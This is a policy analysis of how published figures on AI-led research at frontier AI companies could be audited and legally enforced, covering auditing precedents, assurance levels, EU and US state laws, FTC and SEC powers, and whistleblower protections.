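Most of the numbers that companies publish about their operations are never audited. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2710 ARM Amendment* (2017), an auditor must read the other information in a document that contains audited financial statements and object if any of it conflicts with them, but has no duty to corroborate it. No outside auditor had to check Twitter's user counts, for example, and in April 2022 the company told investors that it had overstated its daily users by up to 1.9 million for three years. Its software had counted several linked accounts as active when a person used only one. If Anthropic repeated its claim of a 45-fold rise in code per engineer in an annual report, its auditor would likewise have to read the claim but would not have to test it.

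Shell's overstated oil and gas reserves are the best-known failure of an unaudited operating figure. An oil company's value depends heavily on its proved reserves, the oil and gas it can be reasonably certain of extracting under current conditions. Its own engineers estimate them from seismic surveys and test wells that outsiders don't see, and the company publishes the totals beside its accounts as unaudited information. On January 9, 2004, Shell announced that 3.9 billion barrels, about a fifth of its proved reserves, did not qualify as proved. Further cuts brought the total reduction to about 4.5 billion barrels.

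Shell had counted the oil and gas as reserves too early, under internal guidelines looser than the SEC's definition. It had booked about half a billion barrels' worth from Gorgon, an undeveloped gas field off Australia, although it had no firm buyers for the gas. Shell had reported that it replaced all the oil and gas it produced between 1998 and 2002 with new reserves, but under the SEC's definition it had replaced only about 80%. Its managers knew of the problem before investors did. In November 2003 the head of exploration wrote to the chairman that he was "sick and tired about lying" about the reserves. Both men lost their jobs, and Shell paid $120 million to the SEC and £17 million to the British regulator.

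Shell misstated its oil and gas reserves by a fifth, even though reserves had a legal definition, because its own staff applied the definition and nobody outside the company repeated their work. Research automation doesn't yet have a legal definition. Like reserves, an automation figure depends on how borderline cases are classified, so looser internal guidelines could raise it even if nobody made up any tasks.

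Shell's overstated reserves also caused errors in its audited accounts. Oil companies deduct the cost of a field from profit in proportion to the share of its reserves they extract each year. Shell's yearly deductions were therefore too small, and it had to restate past profits. The SEC later required oil companies to describe their controls over reserve estimates and the qualifications of the person in charge. AI companies could publish the same two things about their automation figures now, without revealing any research.

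### Checking from inside the company

Shell's internal check on its reserves was a single retired Shell engineer who worked part-time, had no staff, and reported to the managers whose estimates were under review. A proper internal audit department tests the company's controls and reports to the board of directors rather than to the managers it examines. Such departments are standard at listed companies and banks.

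In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe how an internal audit department could examine an AI company's models, the systems around them (such as logging and access controls) or the company's governance. Audits of models provide the most information about dangerous abilities but go out of date fastest, while audits of governance are cheap and stay useful longer. Checking an automation figure would require a systems audit to test whether the logs are complete and a governance audit to establish who may change the definition of "leads".

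They also compare ways of staffing the department. A fully internal team keeps secrets best, but a fully outside one raises fewer doubts about its independence. They favour mixtures in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access. The options for timing range from yearly reviews to continuous auditing. They cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a yearly review of an automation figure would often describe models that staff had already stopped using.

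An internal auditor could recompute the index every month, with no redactions and no risk of handing secrets to a competitor. But internal auditors are employees who often hold shares, and the figure may affect the value of those shares. Anthropic's test for outside evaluators, which excludes anyone with equity in the company, would rule out most of them. Their work is better used as a basis for an outside check. Financial auditors already use internal auditors' work this way, after testing their competence and independence.

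### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on this question comes from pollution. Gujarat, a state in western India, requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator on 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system, in which the plant picks and pays its auditor. For the rest, the researchers made these changes:

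- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They had other engineers repeat about a fifth of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Firms that audited plants under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so incentives mattered as well as the auditors' character. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

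The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which one had the most effect. Smoke readings are also easier to repeat than research grades, because a second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney, while two honest graders may disagree about whether Claude led a task. Still, repeat grading could expose a lenient evaluator. Suppose a second team regrades 60 of the first team's tasks and disagrees about six, and in all six the first team's grade favored the company. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, that would happen about one time in 64.

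METR avoids the payment problem by relying on donations, but it still works at the company's invitation. A regulator could go further by assigning evaluators itself and paying them through a levy on AI companies. In finance, a levy on listed companies and broker-dealers funds the PCAOB's inspectors, though not the auditors, and brings the board $306 million in 2026, according to CFO Dive. Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, because very few teams can do the work, and evaluators who move between competing companies would take knowledge of each company's secrets with them. A fixed evaluator whom the company can't dismiss, with a second team repeating part of the work, would keep most of the benefit.

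### How much assurance an automation figure needs

Brundage and colleagues number their four levels of assurance from AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL stands for AI Assurance Level and is unrelated to the AL0 to AL5 scale for autonomy. They designed the levels for claims about safety and security, but the last column of this table extends them to Anthropic's 26%.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Main evidence | What it could establish about the 26% |
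|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Tests of models, some documents, statements by the company | The figure agrees with the company's documents |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, records of computing power, interviews, repeats of some internal tests | A regraded sample gives about the same share |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Access to everything, continuous monitoring, a full account of computing power | No large body of work is missing from the list |
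| AAL-4 | Continuous; at least as much as AAL-3 | Surprise inspections, several independent teams, proof from the hardware | The company is not deceiving the auditors |

An AAL-2 audit is enough to support the claim that Claude led about 26% of the tasks on Anthropic's list, by Anthropic's definition. AAL-1 is too weak because auditors at that level largely accept what the company tells them. AAL-2 auditors assume that the samples are representative and that nobody is hiding anything, which is reasonable when a company publishes a figure voluntarily and would lose little if the true figure were a few points higher.

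To confirm that a company is under a legal cap, for example that AI led no more than 30% of all its research, an auditor has to know that no work is missing, which takes AAL-3. At that level, Brundage and colleagues also want someone other than the company to pay for the audit, as in Gujarat. If several countries agreed to a cap and each suspected the others' companies of cheating, only AAL-4 would be enough. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

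METR's autumn study of Anthropic falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It falls short of AAL-2 because auditors at that level would have rerun some of Anthropic's tests of its unreleased models. METR's newer, employee-like access could support AAL-2 work on the automation index.

Higher assurance levels would help much less in verifying an uplift figure. AAL-4 auditors could establish that a company reported its staff's answers honestly and hid nothing, but not that the answers were right.

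## Legal powers to demand records and penalties for false figures

Above the lowest assurance level, auditors need records that a company can refuse to hand over. METR has seen such records only because companies agreed to share them. A law could require companies to hand them over. The European Union, California and New York all now have laws for the companies that build the most capable models, but none mentions figures on research automation. An authority that wanted to check such a figure would have to rely on wording that legislators wrote with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in mind.

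| Law | Can an authority demand the records? | Can it send someone in? | What can a false figure cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it needs them to assess compliance with the Act | Experts may test the model, but not enter offices | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the figure is in an answer to the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | No, it receives summaries | No | Up to $1 million, if the figure concerns catastrophic risk or the company's safety framework |
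| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Not yet, though a new office may add reporting rules | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, on the same condition |
| California's SB 813 | No | Only a verifier the company hires | Nothing |

### The EU AI Act

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, which it does through its AI Office. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can request documents, access models, order providers to reduce risks, and impose fines. An amending law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, but the powers over general-purpose models took effect on time.

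Article 91 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets the Commission request the technical documents that the Act requires and anything else "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". An automation figure isn't one of the required documents, so the Commission would have to connect it to one of the company's duties. The most promising is the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The Act's preamble counts models "training other models" among these risks. If a company's risk assessment relied on AI having less than doubled the pace of its research, the Commission could reasonably ask for the calculation and the data behind it. The same request for the share of code that AI writes would be much harder to justify.

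The Act is weak on unreleased models because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A company that uses its best model only in-house could argue that the Commission has no authority to ask what it does with that model.

Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model when the documents were not enough or when it is investigating a systemic risk. According to Mishcon de Reya, it can appoint independent experts and request access to source code or through an API (the interface through which other software uses a model). The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). Such experts could give a model research tasks and measure how much it does unaided. These tests would not show whether staff had actually given it that work,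 and Article 92 includes no right to enter an office, question employees or read their messages.

The fines are high enough to matter even to a large developer, since 3% of a €40 billion turnover is €1.2 billion. The European Commission's text of Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so it doesn't have to prove that the provider lied. The Commission must hear the company first, and the EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

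These fines apply to false answers to the Commission, not to false blog posts. If Anthropic had published 26% when its own records showed 20%, the post alone would not bring a fine under Article 101. But if the Commission could tie the figure to a duty under the Act, it could formally ask Anthropic to confirm the figure and explain its calculation. A misleading reply could then bring a fine, even though Anthropic had published the figure voluntarily.

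The AI Office may not send many such letters soon. It describes informal compliance talks as its "first tool of choice" and formal powers as an option when talks fall short in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's choices in its first months will decide how seriously providers take the EU's code of practice.

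### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models.

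SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This is the part of the Act closest to research automation, which is mostly internal use. But the company writes the summary, and the Act gives the office no power to ask for the assessment itself. The Attorney General has general powers to investigate breaches of state law, but only where there is a possible breach.

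The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the summaries further. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Faster research could make all of these more likely, but a company that didn't think so could leave research speed out of its assessment.

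SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, and whether the company follows its published safety framework. The statement "Claude wrote over 90% of our code" concerns none of these subjects, so Anthropic would very probably owe no penalty under SB 53 even if it had made the number up.

An acceleration figure is more likely to fall under the ban. If a company's framework sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace of progress, a claim to be below that threshold is a claim about how the company is applying its framework. A false claim could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Anthropic's private estimate in August was just below two, so its public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", would probably qualify for the exemption.

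The threshold of 10^26 operations creates another gap. Kaplan wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, though the statutory count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and may not match Kaplan's. One larger model is enough to make a company a frontier developer, but the summaries have to cover only its frontier models, so a smaller model could do most of the company's research without appearing in any summary. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year and consider whether outsiders can verify which companies and models the definitions cover.

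Legislators dropped a requirement for yearly independent third-party audits from SB 53, which would have applied from 2030, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late changes also added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York retreated in a similar way. The law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required a yearly independent audit of large developers' safety protocols and gave state officials access to unredacted protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul complained in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed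 broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Amendments in March 2026 replaced the text with one close to California's law, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains neither the audit nor the access to unredacted files. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same ban on misleading statements and the same exemption as SB 53, so the ban doesn't cover the code share either. The main difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and charge large developers for its costs. The office may consider adding reporting requirements if it decides that they would help safety and transparency, consistent with the Act's purpose.

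This is the best opportunity to obtain automation figures in either state. The office could issue a regulation asking each large developer for a quarterly index, along with its task list, weights and method. A company that failed to send a compliant report would face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Developers would probably challenge the rule in court, arguing that how much research AI does is a business matter. The office could answer that Anthropic's own safety policy treats dramatic acceleration as a danger.

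### Certifying verifiers under SB 813

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on September 9, 2026. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. No company has to hire one. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft would have set up a commission to write a minimum standard and an advanced one. The final law does not include the commission or the two standards.

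A designated verifier may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The company can still choose and pay its own verifier, the arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a companion law that sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing certain audits. SB 813 defines those audits as checks of controls that a company needs to comply with state law. No state law requires an automation figure, so someone who regraded Anthropic's index would not have to register. Earlier drafts would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within a year of auditing it, but the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

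Together the two laws could give a future regulator a list of vetted auditors. But the state will judge verifiers on their ability to assess a model's risks, while checking an automation figure takes other skills, such as sampling work records and reconciling logs with bills.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, does not need an AI-specific law to demand records. In October 2026, CBS News reported (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*) that the agency had subpoenaed both companies in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives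 and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

The FTC's power to obtain records is stronger than anything in the state laws. The agency can compel documents and sworn testimony, and a witness who lies under oath commits a crime. But the FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so its questions have to relate to those. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Anthropic advertises how much of its own code its coding agent writes, and a software firm might buy the agent because of that claim, so the FTC could ask for the calculation. It would have more trouble getting the calculation behind the 26%, because that figure describes how Anthropic works and makes no promise to customers.

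Even if the FTC clearly won a case, the company might not pay much, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order forbidding the conduct, and the company faces fines if it breaks the order.

The FTC's power under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act is better suited to automation figures. It lets the agency order companies to file special reports on their business practices without suspecting them of wrongdoing. In 2024 the agency used this power to study partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers, and sent orders to both Anthropic and OpenAI. It could order the same companies to report figures based on a single definition of AI-led work. The law forbids the agency to publish trade secrets, so the public would probably see only a summary.

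### When a figure enters a securities filing

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions. A company selling shares to the public for the first time files a registration statement with the SEC. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy those shares can sue if the statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake. The executives who signed, the directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement was true.

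That defence gives the banks a reason to check. Their lawyers usually ask for the document behind each important number in a filing, so people outside Anthropic may well have seen how it calculated the code share. If so, they probably looked at a spreadsheet that Anthropic prepared rather than at the repository.

An expert who certifies part of a registration statement, and agrees to be named as its certifier, is liable for that part. If METR certified an automation figure for a share sale, investors could sue METR over it. A non-profit that relies on donations would be unwise to accept that risk without insurance, so stricter liability could drive away the most independent checkers.

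Statements outside a filing, including blog posts, can fall under the SEC's general antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5. Investors who sue under it must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. In April 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud over an automation claim. They alleged that he told investors AI was completing purchases when workers in the Philippines were making them by hand.

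A company takes much less legal risk by publishing a true but uninformative figure than by publishing a false one. Suppose Claude wrote 92% of the code contributions in September, while Anthropic's uplift was only 1.5. An investor who took 92% to mean a tenfold gain in productivity would be drawing a conclusion that Anthropic never stated. The Supreme Court held in 2024, in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners*, that silence violates Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Investors could argue that giving the code share without the uplift is a half-truth, but a cautionary sentence beside the figure would largely defeat that argument without disclosing the uplift.

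The SEC can ask companies to explain their figures as well as report them truthfully. Its 2020 guidance on performance measures calls for companies to define each measure, explain how they calculate it and disclose significant changes in method. If SEC staff pressed Anthropic on these points, readers could learn whether "contributions" in the filing means the same as the merged lines in its earlier figures.

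Consumer and securities law mainly protect buyers, who lose money when a company exaggerates. A regulator who wants to slow down automated research would worry more about understatement, such as a company reporting 20% automation when the true figure is 30%. Few customers or shareholders would have a reason to sue over that.

### When a signed figure deters

A law could aim at errors in both directions through attestation under penalty, in which a responsible person signs a statement that the figure is correct and faces punishment if it is false. None of the AI laws above requires an executive to sign for an automation figure. Listed companies' chief executives have signed for their accounts since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A signature deters a lie only if

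chance of punishment × penalty > gain from the lie.

Suppose a company would save $60 million by reporting 24% instead of a true 30%, because a costly duty starts at 25%. California's maximum fine of $1 million and New York's of $3 million would not deter it even if punishment were certain. An EU-style maximum of $1.2 billion would deter it if the chance of punishment were above 5%. But regulators seldom impose the maximum. If the likely fine were $120 million, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 50%.

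The executive who signs the figures makes a separate calculation. Suppose the executive would gain $3 million in shares and bonuses by reporting a falsely low figure, and considers a conviction as bad as losing $30 million. Lying is then the worse choice for the executive if the chance of conviction is above 10%. If nobody outside the company ever examines the records, the chance of discovery might be 1%. If prosecutors could prove half of the cases discovered, the chance of conviction would be 0.5%, and the expected penalty would be equivalent to losing only $150,000. To outweigh the gain, a conviction would have to be as bad as losing $600 million, or twenty times worse than it is now, and longer prison sentences cannot make it that much worse.

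Now suppose an outside evaluator regrades a random sample of the tasks each quarter and has a 90% chance of noticing a gap that large. The chance of conviction rises to 45% and the expected penalty to $13.5 million, even though the maximum penalty stays the same. A signature therefore adds little by itself but makes an existing check much more effective.

A penalty for false figures cannot deter a company from choosing favourable weights to reach 24%, because the figure is true by the company's own method. The law would have to set the method first. Executives should not have to swear that an uplift figure is right, because nobody can yet measure uplift well enough to know. It would be more sensible for them to swear to facts they can check: that the task list is complete, that staff followed the written method, and that nobody removed or relabelled entries afterwards.

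Penalties for false statements can also make companies say less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the law's ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason not to discuss catastrophic risk at all. The same would apply to automation figures, which Anthropic and OpenAI publish voluntarily. A legislature that punished errors without also requiring publication might end up with fewer figures to check.

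### Employees as a check

Staff can expose a false figure even without an audit, because someone has to produce it. The chance of exposure depends on how many people know. If 20 employees know that a manager relabelled tasks, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 33% (1 − 0.98^20). If three know, it is about 6%. In the executive's calculation, the expected penalty is about $5 million with 20 witnesses and $0.9 million with three, so lying is profitable on average with three witnesses but not with 20. The true chances of exposure could be lower, because employees on the same team who all fear dismissal don't decide independently.

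Legal protection makes each person more likely to speak up. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who report a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

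Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the automation index, or a data analyst who notices that someone changed its weights, probably isn't covered. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but only when they report suspected violations of law. Overstating the share of AI-led work in a blog post may break no law, in which case an engineer who reports it may have no protection. Neither law offers much protection to someone who goes to a journalist instead of an authority. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

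Employees who report false figures have more protection once those figures reach investors. Federal law forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected securities fraud, and the SEC pays informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. An employee who reports a false code share in a filing therefore has legal protection and a possible reward, but may have neither when reporting a false autonomy figure in a research post. A legislature could fix this by protecting any employee or contractor who reports to a named authority that a published automation figure is materially wrong.

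### A statutory right of audit

The most direct solution is a law giving an authority the right to check automation figures. The authority would choose the evaluator, who could draw samples from the logs, inspect cloud bills and staff lists, and interview employees. The company would have to keep its records for several years, and the authority would publish the result as a percentage, with a margin of error and a description of the method.

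The main argument for a legal right to demand records is that voluntary access is least reliable when it matters most, because a company that is close to a threshold or has fallen out with its evaluator can decline requests or end the arrangement. Voluntary access also covers only the companies that volunteer, and a slowdown agreement would need figures from all of them. A legal right would also let evaluators criticise a company without worrying about losing access. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement for a related reason, to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They also suggest that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing contracts, which would need no new power of inspection but would reach only companies that want government customers.

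The most serious objection is that audits could expose trade secrets. An evaluator who reads a sample of transcripts learns which experiments worked, and a leak could help competitors speed up. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, so a government that discloses them after promising confidentiality may owe compensation. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it held that businesses must usually be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand for their records before being punished for refusing it. Neither ruling forbids an audit right, but a company could use the review to delay an audit for months, and a figure that rises four points a month would be out of date by then. Lawmakers could reduce the delay by specifying in advance which records an evaluator may see and requiring transcripts to stay on the company's premises.

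Cost is a weaker objection. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of model credits, according to Stan. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the state's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year merely on enrolling auditors under a 2025 draft of the bill. But if a state audited five companies four times a year, at $1 million per audit, the total would be $20 million, or $4 million per company. The state laws reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so each would pay less than 0.8% of its revenue. New York already has a mechanism for charging developers. It would be better to use it for the evaluator's computing costs as well, because OpenAI gave METR the credits for free, and the model METR used came from the same family as the one that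 took part in the attack.

Critics also doubt that states have the expertise. Few officials could tell whether Claude led an experiment, and an AI company can pay several times a government salary. The EU addresses this by appointing independent experts, and SB 813's list of verifiers could serve the same purpose in California. New York's Department of Financial Services is new to AI, but it has experience with confidential records and uncooperative managers. When it was created in 2011, it took over the work of the state's Banking Department, which had examined banks for decades. Experts are still scarce, and most of them come from the companies or hope to work with them, which makes the cooling-off period that California dropped more important.

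Federal law might override a state audit right. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York's separate standard is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace state rules with a single federal standard. SB 53 already does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

The antitrust objection is that publishing the figures could help competitors coordinate. Competitors who exchange current, detailed data about their plans risk breaking the law for this reason. Reporting to a regulator is not an agreement between competitors, but a regulator that published the figures promptly could give companies the same information. Industry totals, which Chan and colleagues suggest, reveal a lot about each company when there are few of them. If three developers report and the published average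 is 30%, the one that reported 26% knows that the other two average 32%. With two developers, each can work out the other's figure exactly. The regulator could instead publish only whether each company is above or below a threshold, and release the percentages a year later.
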